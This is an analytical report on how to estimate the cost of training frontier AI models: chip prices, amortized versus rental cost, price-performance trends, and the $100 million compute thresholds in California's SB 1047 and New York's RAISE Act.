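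Part of this difference is probably real. Google doesn't pay Nvidia's markup, which grew over those years, so its costs may well have risen more slowly than other developers' costs. In that case, 2.4× fairly describes the whole frontier and 3× describes the developers who use Nvidia chips. But the flat TPU cost comes mostly from the formula, so we can't tell from the data whether the saving is real or an artifact. The trend line also fits better without the TPU models, as one would expect if the imputed costs added noise, but dropping almost half of the sample changes more than the noise.

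Replacing the old TPU costs with newer estimates based on the chips' parts would have an unclear overall effect on the growth rate. The estimated cost of a TPU v4 falls from about $5,200 to $3,400, which lowers the hardware cost of any model trained on it by a third and probably flattens the trend further. But a TPU v7 costs Google about $12,000, so the cost of runs on the newest chips would rise faster than the old formula suggests.

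Epoch AI's earlier *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* priced every system from the general trend in GPU performance per dollar rather than from individual chip prices. It found that costs grew by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year (1.6×) for six large-scale systems, and by 0.49 (3.1×) for a weighted mixture of growth rates. The choice of models can therefore change the estimated growth rate as much as the choice of price.

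### How far off a single estimate can be

An estimate for one model is less certain than a growth rate, which averages over many models. Cottier and colleagues simulated the effect of the uncertainty in each input. The 90% range for amortized cost is 0.3 to 4 times the estimate for models trained on GPUs and 0.2 to 5 times for models trained on TPUs. The ranges for acquisition cost are narrower, at 0.5 to 2 times for GPUs and 0.2 to 4 times for TPUs, because acquisition cost doesn't depend on how long the run lasted.

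The cost ranges are very wide for the two most expensive models in the study. GPT-4 could have cost between $12 million and $160 million. Google's Gemini Ultra, with a central estimate of $30 million, could have cost between $6 million and $150 million. Nobody outside the two companies can say with any confidence which cost more. Chip-hours are uncertain by a factor of three and the price of a TPU by a factor of four, so price is the larger source of uncertainty for a TPU-trained model.

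Lowering the depreciation rate to 0.10 orders of magnitude a year reduces the estimates by 15% on average, and raising it to 0.18 increases them by 10%. The effect is limited because faster depreciation makes an older chip worth less when training starts, but the run then uses up a larger share of that value.

Cottier and colleagues could check their estimates against only two models for which both the chip use and the cost are public. One is BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter language model from the research collaboration BigScience. It took about 1.16 million A100-hours, and the grant for the whole project was €3 million. The final run used 37% of the project's energy, so its share of the grant comes to about $1.2 million. This is between the amortized estimate of $0.8 million and the rental estimate of $2 million, and somewhat closer to the amortized one.

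The other is OPT-175B, which Meta trained for 793.5 hours. Its engineers recorded a cost of $2,500 an hour in their logbook, or $1.98 million in total. The rental estimate of $1.5 million was 25% too low, and the amortized estimate of $0.7 million was 65% too low.

These checks are mildly reassuring for GPUs, because all four estimates were within a factor of three of the reported cost, as expected from the simulated ranges. But the reported costs are uncertain, since one is a share of a grant and the other depends on a round hourly rate. If a cloud provider charged that rate, the amortized estimate should have been lower. Both models also cost less than a tenth as much as GPT-4. Neither was trained on TPUs, so the imputed TPU costs remain unchecked.

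### One run at three prices

Consider a run of 50 million chip-hours on TPU v7, which would occupy about 22,800 chips for three months. At Epoch AI's median chip price, the acquisition cost is $24,200 per chip with its server and network. If the chips are new when training begins, the amortized cost is

$24,200 × 0.32 ÷ 8,760 = $0.89 per chip-hour

A customer with Anthropic's estimated contract would pay $1.60. Google's list price, as reported by Redress Compliance, depends on how long the customer commits.

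| Price used | Per chip-hour | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Amortized acquisition cost, before energy | $0.89 | $45 million |
| Anthropic's estimated contract rate | $1.60 | $80 million |
| List price, three-year commitment | $5.40 | $270 million |
| List price, one-year commitment | $8.40 | $420 million |
| List price, on demand | $12.00 | $600 million |

Electricity adds at most $5 million if each chip accounts for 1.2 kilowatts, including cooling, and power costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. That brings the owner's cost to about $50 million, close to the $52 million implied by SemiAnalysis' internal cost of $1.03 per chip-hour.

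No one would pay the on-demand figure of $600 million for three months' rent, because buying all 22,800 chips with their servers and network would cost about $550 million. Even the three-year rate, which Cottier and colleagues would have used by default, gives six times the amortized cost. Their rule of thumb that rental estimates are about twice the amortized cost came from older chips, mostly Nvidia's, and it doesn't hold for Ironwood.

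Disagreements about the chip's cost and depreciation change the estimate much less. If Google pays $8,000 for a TPU v7 instead of $12,000, the amortized cost of the run falls from $45 million to $30 million. Depreciation rates between 0.10 and 0.18 give $32 million to $57 million. This range is wider than in the study because a new chip has no earlier loss of value to offset the change in rate. Spreading the hardware cost evenly over five years, as an accountant might, gives $28 million. All of these estimates are below Anthropic's $80 million.

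The right price depends on whose cost the analyst wants to measure. For a model that Google trains itself, the best estimate of what the run used up is about $50 million, plus an unknown share of the cost of designing the chip. For a developer that rents on Anthropic's terms, the run costs $80 million, because the developer pays the extra $30 million. A list price is appropriate only for estimating what the run would cost a customer with no bargaining power, and such customers don't train frontier models.

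### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The Chinese company DeepSeek based its widely discussed $5.576 million training cost for V3, a model released in December 2024, on an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, although it had its own cluster of 2,048 chips. It reported that training took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, versions of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, with the same peak rate but slower connections between chips.

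The figure covers only the hours of the official training run, about 57 days on that cluster. DeepSeek stated that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out staff, data and the purchase of the hardware. If each H800 cost $35,000 with its share of the server, as in the earlier H100 example, the 2,048 chips and their servers cost about $72 million. heise online's *DeepSeek* called the $5.6 million probably only a small part of the total bill and reported that the company was said to have access to 60,000 GPUs, about 30 times as many as the run used.

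Many commentators took $5.6 million as the cost of developing the model and compared it with the billions that American companies were spending on data centers. They were comparing the rent for one run with the cost of buying entire fleets of chips. The same mistake with GPT-4 would be to compare the $40 million cost of the training run with the $800 million cost of buying the hardware, and conclude that the cost of training had fallen to a twentieth.

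The $2 price was reasonable. Cottier and colleagues' depreciation rate, applied to a new $35,000 chip, gives about $1.29 an hour, or $3.6 million for the run. Even at $8.07, CoreWeave's current on-demand price for an H100, the same hours would cost only $22.5 million. No plausible price would bring the run's cost to $100 million. Some critics attacked the assumed rent, but what the figure left out mattered much more.

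Comparing GPU-hours instead of dollars avoids having to choose a price. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, pointed out that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B used 30.84 million GPU-hours, 11 times as many as DeepSeek-V3. That supports the view that DeepSeek trained its model very efficiently. But neither number includes experiments, so the comparison doesn't show that DeepSeek's whole research program was 11 times cheaper than Meta's.

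### Estimates for newer models

The training run for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, is still the largest on Epoch AI's public record, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Epoch AI estimates that it took 246 million H100-hours and priced it in two ways. One multiplies the hours by a rent of $1.90 to $2.20 per hour. The other adds the depreciation of purchased GPUs to the cost of 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. Both gave a median of $490 million.

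In 2024 the corresponding methods differed by a factor of two. The later estimates most likely agree because Epoch AI used the market rent for H100s, about $2 an hour, instead of a hyperscaler's list price. Competition had by then brought market rents close to the cost of owning the chips. At the $5.19 an hour that AWS charged for a reserved H100 in August 2026, the same run would cost $1.3 billion. The agreement between the two methods is good evidence for the price, but not for the 246 million hours that both methods use. Epoch AI derived those hours from xAI's public statements, which it describes as often vague.

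For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, even the size of the cluster is uncertain. Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low values together give $130 million, and the high values give $1.2 billion. Between these two estimates, the number of chip-hours differs by a factor of 4.6 and the price by a factor of two. The true cost is very unlikely to be near either end, since all three guesses would have to be wrong in the same direction.

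If nothing is known about the cluster, analysts start from an estimate of the number of calculations. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use the formula

cost = operations ÷ (peak rate × utilization × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Utilization is the share of the peak rate, in operations per second, that a training run achieves. For the main phase of training, they assume a utilization of 15% to 35% and a price of $1.50 to $3.

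Epoch AI lists Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, at 1.5 × 10^26 training operations. It labels that number speculative and thinks the true value is probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. At the listed number, the run would cost about $340 million, assuming an H100's peak rate of about 10^15 operations per second, 25% utilization and a price of $2 per chip-hour. The next table changes one input at a time.

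| Input | Range | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 | $110 million to $450 million |
| Utilization | 35% to 15% | $240 million to $560 million |
| Price per GPU-hour | $1.50 to $3.00 | $250 million to $510 million |

For a closed model like this one, price is therefore the smallest of the three uncertainties, as long as the developer used Nvidia chips. If Anthropic trained Opus 4 mostly on Trainium, neither the $2 nor the 25% applies, and the calculation would have to start again with much less certain prices.

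Most later summaries rely on estimates like these. For example, Hugging Face's *Compute and Competition in AI* cites Epoch AI's data to support its statement that the cost of several notable models passed $100 million in the last year, not counting experiments.

### The forecast of a billion-dollar run

In 2024 Cottier and colleagues extrapolated their trend to predict that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027. That is 3.8 years after GPT-4 appeared in March 2023, and growth of 2.4× a year over that period would raise GPT-4's $40 million training cost to $1.1 billion. At 3× a year, the rate when TPUs are excluded, the cost would be $2.6 billion. At 2×, the bottom of their 90% range, it would be about $560 million.

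No public estimate of a training run's cost has yet reached $1 billion. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the record cost in Epoch AI's database through July 2026, in 2023 dollars. The record is in the hundreds of millions, roughly ten times GPT-4's cost.

The forecast looked too cautious at first. Growth of 2.4× a year would have put the record at about $310 million when Grok 4 appeared, 2.3 years after GPT-4, but Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 was $490 million. The record had risen by about 2.9× a year between the two models, nearly the rate for models trained without TPUs. No larger run has been publicly reported in the 17 months since Grok 4 appeared.

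One possible reason is that developers stopped making each model so much bigger than the last. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, earlier GPT models were each about 100 times larger than their predecessors, and at that rate GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations for the first phase of training alone. OpenAI broke the pattern after GPT-4.5 had a disappointing reception.

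The other explanation is that developers disclose less. Epoch AI could make its estimate for Grok 4 only because xAI had talked publicly about its cluster. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, still estimates that training compute grows 5× a year and training costs grow 3.5× a year. Money is hardly an obstacle either. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure from July to September 2026, so a $1 billion run would cost about a tenth of that.

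At Grok 4's cost per operation, $1 billion buys about 10^27 operations. On chips a year newer, it might buy 1.5 × 10^27, three times the size of Grok 4's run. At least one developer has quite likely trained a model on that scale by now, though an outsider can't confirm it. Read strictly, the forecast covered only publicly announced models with an estimated cost, and it will probably miss by about half.

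The choice of price could also make the forecast seem to have come true early. Grok 4's estimated training cost exceeds $1 billion at any rent above $4.07 an hour, which is less than AWS, Google or CoreWeave charges for an H100 on demand. But the forecast was for amortized cost, so an estimate based on those rents would not be a fair test of it.

### Experiments, staff and idle chips

These figures cover only the final training run, which produces the released model. Developers also pay for experiments, failed attempts, smaller trial versions and models they never release. Cottier and colleagues estimated that total compute for a model is 1.2 to 4 times that of its final run, with a median of 2.2. They estimated the hardware cost of GPT-4 over its whole development at $90 million, more than twice the cost of the final run. Pay for research staff, including company shares, made up 29% to 49%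 of total development cost for the four models they examined this way.

More recent evidence suggests that the multiple is higher than Cottier and colleagues' figure. Denain and Wu compared the cost of final training runs with each company's total spending on compute for research and development. The final runs made up 9.6% of the total at OpenAI in 2024, and 22.6% and 12.3% at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai over periods ending in 2025. Total spending on research and development compute was therefore about four to ten times the cost of the final runs. The comparison with Cottier and colleagues isn't exact, because the company totals also include basic research that can't be attributed to any single model.

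The totals vary in quality. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed theirs when they listed their shares in Hong Kong. OpenAI's $5 billion comes from press reports on investor documents, and $2 billion of it depends on Epoch AI's guess that OpenAI spreads its research compute over two years. Z.ai's total covers only the compute it buys from outside suppliers. The company also owns some equipment, so the true share of its compute that went to final runs could be lower.

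Idle time also adds to the cost. Developers wait between experiments, restart failed jobs and look for bugs while the chips lose value or the rent comes due. In the TPU v7 example, if the chips stood idle a quarter of the time and the run's cost included its share of those hours, the amortized cost would rise from $45 million to about $59 million. A customer with a five-year contract likewise pays rent for idle hours.

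Even the share of compute spending that goes to final training runs depends on an assumed price. Denain and Wu know roughly what MiniMax paid for compute in total, $141 million, but they had to value its final runs at an assumed rent of $1.50 to $3 an hour, with a midpoint of about $2.10. The midpoint gives a share of 22.6%, which falls to about 16% at $1.50 and rises to 32% at $3. One video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of the estimated cost of those final runs, and its compute is also a guess. Without the Hailuo models, the share would be about 12%.

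## Can we still tell how fast compute is getting cheaper?

The depreciation rate in those training-cost estimates, 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, comes from studies of price-performance, which is the number of calculations per second a chip can do per dollar of its price. Analysts also use price-performance to forecast how much compute a budget will buy in a few years. Price-performance was fairly easy to measure when most chips had public prices. Now Nvidia's flagships have no list price, and analysts have to estimate the price of Google's and Amazon's chips.

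Chips are only part of the reason AI gets cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (Thompson, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, which also reflects better algorithms and competition between AI companies. The fastest hardware improvement reported in the studies below, 49% a year, would account for about a sixth to a quarter of that fall on a logarithmic scale.

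### Earlier studies

In 2022 Epoch AI merged two datasets into a list of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, most of which had a known price. Performance per dollar grew about 32% a year, doubling every 2.46 years. For the 26 GPUs in the list that researchers had used to train notable models, it doubled every 2.07 years. Epoch AI suspected that part of this difference came from AI labs choosing better GPUs over time, which would make the trend look faster even if the hardware improved at the same pace. It recommended using a doubling time of 2.5 years.

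The 0.14 figure comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), which covered 33 chips. A third figure, 30% a year, is based on Epoch AI's database of leading AI chips. To calculate it, Epoch AI took the price of Nvidia's eight-GPU server at each chip's release, divided it by eight and adjusted it for inflation. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* also uses purchase prices, and it leaves out TPUs.

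| Data | Price used | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | GPU prices | 32% |
| 33 AI chips, 2010–2023 | Release price, or cloud rent if there is none | 38% |
| Leading data center GPUs | Eight-GPU server, divided by eight | 30% |
| 24 AI chips, weighted by spending, 2023–2025 | Purchase price or procurement cost | 49% |

The first three rates are close together, and the differences between them are within the uncertainty of the estimates.

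### Weighting chips by spending

The last row is Epoch AI's current measure, and its dashboard still gave 49% as the headline figure in November 2026. The older studies treated each chip model as one data point, however many units the company sold. Epoch AI now calculates an average for all the chips sold in each quarter:

performance per dollar = sum of (performance × units sold) ÷ sum of (price × units sold)

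Performance here is total processing performance (TPP), the chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. The average is weighted by spending, so a chip that accounts for half the spending has half the weight. It grew 49% a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 36% to 66%.

Average performance per dollar rose only about 6% a year through mid-2024, because most of the money went to the same chip, the H100, which improved on this measure only a little as its price fell. The H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, also held the average down, by about 8% in the third quarter of 2024. Then Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over, and the average roughly doubled in a year.

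Because the trend has jumps, its growth rate depends on where the series ends. The series stops in late 2025, just after a jump, and Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, had not yet contributed any revenue by July 2026, according to Epoch AI. If performance per dollar stayed flat in 2026, the fitted growth rate since 2023 would fall from 49% to about 41%. But a longer comparison supports the faster rate, since the GB300, the newer Blackwell chip, delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 did in 2016, which is also about 49% a year.

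### Testing the pricing rule

Like Epoch AI's chip sales data, the series uses purchase prices for Nvidia's chips and procurement costs for Google's and Amazon's. On this basis, TPU v6e provides 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as the H100.

Epoch AI's 2023 study used a different rule for chips without a release price. It took the rent on Google Cloud, assumed that 40% was profit, and compared the rest with purchase prices spread over two years. Under that rule, a TPU v6e rented at the on-demand price of $2.70 an hour would be worth about $28,000, nearly seven times the $4,100 that Epoch AI now uses, and would be slightly less cost-effective than an H100. At the three-year commitment price, it would be worth about $12,800.

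A simple test of the current rule is to triple the prices of TPU v6e and Trainium2, to about $12,000 each. This makes them roughly as cost-effective as Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which might be the case if Google and Amazon sold them at the highest price buyers would accept. The next table shows the result for the fourth quarter of 2025, with performance per dollar relative to an H100 at its 2025 price.

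| Chip | Performance per dollar | Spending (billions) | Performance per dollar, repriced | Spending, repriced (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | 1.00 | $0.6 | 1.00 | $0.6 |
| GB200 | 1.76 | $15.5 | 1.76 | $15.5 |
| GB300 | 2.33 | $32.0 | 2.33 | $32.0 |
| Trainium2 | 4.38 | $1.3 | 1.46 | $4.0 |
| TPU v6e | 5.88 | $1.6 | 1.96 | $4.9 |
| Other | 2.42 | $9.0 | 2.42 | $9.0 |
| All chips | 2.32 | $60.1 | 2.12 | $66.1 |

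The average falls by only 9%, because Nvidia's chips account for 80% of the spending. The test understates the effect, since "Other" includes TPU v7. The figure for that category rose from 1.81 to 2.42 in one quarter as production of v7 increased. If the rest of the category did not change, v7 accounted for $2 billion to $2.5 billion of its spending, and tripling v7's price as well lowers the overall average to about 2.0, 15% below the original.

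Tripling is also close to the most the evidence supports. Morgan Stanley's forecast for TPU systems implies that outside customers will pay about 1.4 times what the systems cost Google. Raising the price of every in-house chip by that factor would lower the average by only 3% or 4%.

The effect on the growth rate is smaller still. Tripling the price of every TPU and Trainium2 leaves growth at about 50% a year, almost exactly the original 49%. In-house chips made up about 15% of spending in early 2023 and 9% in late 2025, so the higher prices lower both ends of the series by similar amounts. Tripling only the prices of TPU v6e and Trainium2 in every quarter seems to reduce growth to 40%, but this is misleading because the older TPUs in "Other" keep their low prices. The full calculation separates those TPUs from "Other" using unit counts that Epoch AI published in January 2026.

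### If in-house chips gain share

This result depends on in-house chips keeping a small and fairly steady share of spending. If their share at procurement cost is *s*, tripling their price divides the average by 1 + 2*s*. The average falls by 15% if the share is 9%, by 29% if it is 20%, and by 38% if it is 30%.

In-house chips' share of AI chip spending has probably risen since 2025. Broadcom's AI chip revenue rose 221% year over year in its third quarter of fiscal 2026, according to Fierce Network, and about $11 billion of that revenue probably came from custom accelerators. In the last quarter of Epoch AI's series, spending on all in-house chips was about $5 billion. If spending on other chips had stayed at $55 billion, Broadcom's custom chips alone would make up about 17% of the total. Nvidia's sales have probably grown too, so the share may well be lower.

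A rising share of in-house chips would also distort the growth rate. If that share went from 9% to 20% of spending in one year, a series that uses procurement cost would grow about 19% more that year than one that uses the tripled prices, even if no chip had improved. Part of that gain would be real for Google and Amazon, which do get more compute for their money, but a developer who buys Nvidia chips would get none of it.

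Epoch AI plans to average the TPU price over all customers, which will cause a break in the other direction. If Google sells half of its v7 chips to outsiders for 40% more than it pays, the average price rises by 20% and the chip's measured performance per dollar falls by 17%.

The series leaves out Microsoft's Maia, Meta's MTIA, and chips from smaller designers such as Cerebras and Groq. This probably made little difference in 2025. If the missing chips were 2% of spending and five times as cost-effective as an H100, including them would raise the average by about 2%. At 10% of spending, they would raise it by about 12%. Broadcom's shipments of custom chips to Meta and OpenAI are growing, so leaving them out will matter more in the 2026 figures.

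### Which calculations to count

How analysts measure performance can matter more than how they measure price. In the spending-weighted series, the GB300 gives 33% more performance per dollar than the GB200, although it costs more. But Epoch AI's chip counts, which use 8-bit performance, treat each chip as equivalent to about 2.5 H100s. The GB300 most likely scores higher in the series because it is about 50% faster at 4-bit arithmetic, which counts toward TPP.

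With 8-bit performance, the GB300's figure in the table would be about 1.5 instead of 2.33, lower than the GB200's. The average for late 2025 would fall from 2.32 to about 1.9, and annual growth since 2023 would fall from 49% to about 40%. Tripling the price of every in-house chip would change these figures much less. The 8-bit measure is probably better for training because, as Epoch AI understands it, the major labs now widely train in 8-bit formats.

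Peak calculation rates may understate progress in running finished models. Epoch AI's *AI chips* summarizes an analysis by Jason Li, which found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Li's measure accounts for memory and the connections between chips. Since the same spending paid for both, performance per dollar on Li's measure would have grown by a factor about 1.8 times as large.

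### Circular estimates

Analysts can't measure price-performance with the TPU prices that Cottier and colleagues scaled from GPU prices, because those prices already assume a trend of 38% a year. For a TPU released *t* years after the GPU, dividing its performance by its estimated price gives

TPU performance ÷ TPU price = (GPU performance ÷ GPU price) × 1.38^t

The TPU's own performance cancels out, so a TPU half as fast would be assigned half the price and have the same performance per dollar. Every TPU priced this way therefore improves on the GPU's performance per dollar by exactly 38% a year, regardless of how fast it is. Adding these prices to a dataset would make the trend look better supported without adding any evidence. Even the 38% may not come entirely from sold chips, since the 2023 study could use cloud rents with an assumed profit margin.

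Estimates from the cost of a TPU's parts avoid this problem because they don't depend on the GPU trend. At Epoch AI's median prices, a dollar bought Google about 4.7 times as much computing power with TPU v7 as with TPU v4. That is an improvement of 47% a year if v4 dates from 2021, or 56% if it dates from May 2022, when Google offered a preview to cloud customers. Computing power per dollar has probably improved faster for TPUs than the 38% a year assumed in the older method, though an error in the estimate of Broadcom's margin for either chip would change the result.

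Training-cost models also use the trend as the rate at which hardware loses value. At 49% a year instead of 38%, the earlier example run of 50 million hours on new TPU v7 chips would cost $55 million instead of $45 million. So if in-house chips gained share and pushed up the measured trend, the estimated cost of a training run would rise even though the chips it used were unchanged. Progress in new chips is also an imperfect guide to the value of old ones. At 49% a year, an H100 should keep only 30% of its value after three years, but rents for H100s of about that age rose sharply in early 2026.

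### Making, buying and renting

"Cheaper compute" could mean chips that cost less to make, to buy or to rent. The TPU v6e is cheaper than the H100 in all three senses, but how much cheaper varies a great deal. The table gives the amounts per H100-equivalent. The rents are Google's September 2026 prices for chips reserved for fixed dates.

| | H100 | TPU v6e | TPU advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of parts | $3,320 | $1,900 | 1.8× |
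| Price the owner pays | $26,000 | $4,400 | 5.9× |
| Rent per hour | $5.20 | $2.04 | 2.6× |

Most of the 5.9× advantage comes from Nvidia's profit rather than a better chip. Google passes some of the saving on to its cloud customers. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) cites a Google claim that TPU v6e has about four times the price-performance of an H100 for language models, which is close to the 3.8× implied by Google's on-demand prices for the two chips. But the advantage falls to about 1.3× if the customer rents the H100 from a neocloud, where the average price was $2.74 an hour in October.

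The cost of parts shows how far prices could fall if chip designers gave up their profits. A standalone B200 has about 2.3 times the performance of an H100 and costs $6,400 to make, so Nvidia's parts cost per unit of performance fell by only about 16% in two years, while the price to buyers roughly halved. If both cost estimates are right, most of the gain for buyers came from Nvidia charging about 5.5 times its costs for the B200, down from 9 times for the H100. The comparison is rough because the estimates come from different firms, but Nvidia can't keep cutting its margins indefinitely.

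Buyers also need more than chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) examined 500 systems built from 2019 to 2025 and found that their performance doubled every nine months while their hardware cost doubled every year. Performance per dollar therefore rose by about 26% a year, compared with 49% in the chip-only series. The two series cover different periods, but performance per dollar may well be rising more slowly for whole clusters than for chips alone.

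No comparable series exists for renters, and the gains from new chips can take a long time to reach them. In August 2026 AWS charged $12.36 an hour for a reserved B200 and $5.19 for a reserved H100. The B200 cost 2.4 times as much for about 2.3 times the performance, so renters got no more compute for their money from the newer chip. A series for renters would have to follow contract prices per unit of performance over several years, but cloud companies and their largest customers keep those prices private.

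## Can a law set its threshold in dollars of compute?

An analyst who is unsure what compute costs can publish a range, but a law that regulates only expensive training runs needs a single threshold, and every developer has to know which side of it a run falls on. The California and New York legislatures both passed bills that set the threshold at $100 million of compute. Neither threshold is law today, and in California the difficulty of comparing costs between developers was probably part of the reason.

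### What the two bills counted

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a compute cost of more than $100 million. Developers were to make a reasonable estimate of that cost themselves, using the "average market prices of cloud compute" when training began. Fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) would have created a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million. Developers of covered models would have had to write safety plans, build in a way to shut the model down and hire outside auditors. Both houses passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month.

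New York's legislature passed the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, with the same two conditions but a narrower definition of cost. Developers were to use "average published market prices of cloud compute in the United States" and count only the final training run. Legislators added the words "published" and "final training run" after the New York State Senate's first print of the act (2025). "Published" seems to rule out private contract prices. Counting only the final training run leaves out experiments and failed attempts, which take up most of a developer's research compute.

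The RAISE Act also covered distilled models, which a developer trains on the output of a larger model, if the compute cost more than $5 million. A distillation run as long as DeepSeek-V3's 2.788 million chip-hours would exceed that threshold at rates above about $1.79 an hour. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) gives $5 million as the general threshold for a single model, but that was the rule in the bill's first print. In the final version, the $5 million threshold applied only to distillation.

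A company also had to have spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. Any company that had trained one ordinary frontier model had already met this requirement, so it affected only companies that distilled other developers' models.

### A developer that owns its chips

Under both definitions, a developer that trains on its own chips has to price the run as if it had rented them. Regulators therefore don't need to find out what Google pays Broadcom for a TPU. The rule also treats owners and renters alike, so a company can't escape the law by building its own chips cheaply.

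But there has to be a rental price. The earlier example run of 50 million chip-hours on TPU v7 crosses $100 million at $2.00 an hour. At Google's list prices of $5.40 to $12.00, a renter would pay $270 million to $600 million, although the run would cost Google only about $50 million. At the $1.60 that Anthropic is estimated to pay, the run costs $80 million and is exempt. New York's use of the word "published" suggests that list prices apply. Under California's wording, a developer could have argued that large private contracts are the real market for 22,800 chips, since nobody rents that many at list price.

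Some new chips, such as Google's eighth-generation TPUs as of August 2026, have no rental price. A developer that trained on them before Google set one would have to use the price of an older TPU or an Nvidia chip, and neither definition includes a rule for doing so.

### Choosing a price

Even for H100s, which have many published prices, the choice of price can decide whether a given amount of compute crosses a dollar threshold. The next table shows the cost of 50 million H100-hours under three price measures that SemiAnalysis publishes, at the start of the early 2026 shortage and near its peak.

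| Measure | Price in October 2025 | Cost of the run | Price in March 2026 | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-year contracts (midpoint) | $1.70 | $85 million | $2.35 | $118 million |
| Composite index | $2.84 | $142 million | $2.80 | $140 million |
| On demand | $2.20–$3.00 | $110–$150 million | Sold out | No price |

A developer that started training in October 2025 could have put the run above or below the threshold, depending on which published price it used. Using the contract survey, which put the run below the threshold, would have been easy to defend because the survey is the better guide to what large customers paid. By March, the same survey would have put an identical run above the threshold, so higher demand alone would have made the developer subject to the law.

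Fixing the price at the start of training protects a developer from price changes during the run, but not from a run that takes longer than planned. At $2.00 per chip-hour, a developer that budgeted 48 million chip-hours would expect to spend $96 million. If the run took 5% longer, the cost would pass $100 million.

Prices would also have affected the fines under SB 1047. For the most serious violations, the maximum was 10% of the cost of the compute at average cloud prices, or 30% for repeat violations. For the TPU v7 run, 10% is $27 million at Google's three-year rate and $60 million at its on-demand rate. A court would have had to choose the price, because the clause on fines doesn't leave the assessment to the developer. The first version of New York's bill also tied fines to compute cost, but the legislature replaced the percentages with fixed maximums of $10 million and $30 million.

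### When the dollar test makes a difference

Because both bills also required 10^26 operations, the $100 million condition could only exempt models. Spending $100 million on 10^26 operations works out to $1 per 10^18 operations. If compute costs more than that, every model past 10^26 operations also costs more than $100 million, so the dollar condition exempts none of them. If compute costs less, the dollar condition raises the number of operations a developer can use before the law applies.

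Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 operations and 246 million H100-hours, or about 2 × 10^18 operations per H100-hour. At that rate, the break-even rent for an H100 is about $2.03 an hour, and the run in the table comes to just over 10^26 operations. The dollar test would have raised the effective threshold to about 1.2 × 10^26 operations at October's contract price of $1.70, but would have had no effect at March's $2.35.

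The difference is larger for TPU v7, which does about 2.3 times as much per hour. Its break-even rent is about $4.70, assuming it reaches the same share of its peak rate. All of Google's list prices are above that, so the threshold stays at 10^26 operations. But at $1.60 an hour, $100 million pays for nearly 3 × 10^26. The choice of price could therefore almost triple the compute a TPU owner could use to train a model without being regulated.

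These figures depend on how efficiently developers use their chips. At the 25% utilization assumed earlier for Claude Opus 4, the 50 million H100-hours give only 4.5 × 10^25 operations, so neither bill would cover the run, whatever the rental price. At the same utilization, a price of $1.60 an hour raises the threshold for TPU v7 only to about 1.3 × 10^26 operations.

### What replaced the dollar test

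| Law or bill | Test for the model | Test for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million | None |
| RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | The same, or a distilled model costing over $5 million | Over $100 million on frontier models in total |
| SB 53 (2025) | Over 10^26 operations | Annual revenue over $500 million for the heavier duties |
| RAISE Act as amended | Over 10^26 operations | Annual revenue over $500 million for the heavier duties |

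After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to advise on regulating frontier models. In their final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues (2025) concluded that operation counts may be the most attractive measure of a developer's costs. They wrote that alternatives such as monetary cost are "difficult to calibrate across different developers", which fairly describes the TPU problem. That difficulty is the most likely reason that SB 53, the narrower bill that followed, had no compute-cost test.

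*SB 53* (2025), a July staff analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, explains that the bill's author later agreed to add a $100 million revenue threshold to avoid burdening start-ups. The committee took that figure from a proposal by Anthropic. By the time of the committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), legislators had raised it to $500 million in response to opponents. Smaller developers that pass 10^26 operations still have to publish a basic report on each model and report serious safety incidents.

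Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes late changes that brought New York's act closer to California's SB 53, but it still lists $100 million of compute spending as New York's test. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, then repealed the 2025 text and adopted California's two thresholds. The new version takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The apparent motive was consistency between the two states, so the change is only weak evidence that the dollar test was unworkable.

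### Dollars, operations or revenue

The best argument for a dollar test is that compute gets cheaper. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million today and price-performance improves by 38% a year, they will cost about $20 million in five years. A law based only on an operation count would then apply to companies spending a fifth as much unless someone updated it, while a dollar test would exempt them automatically.

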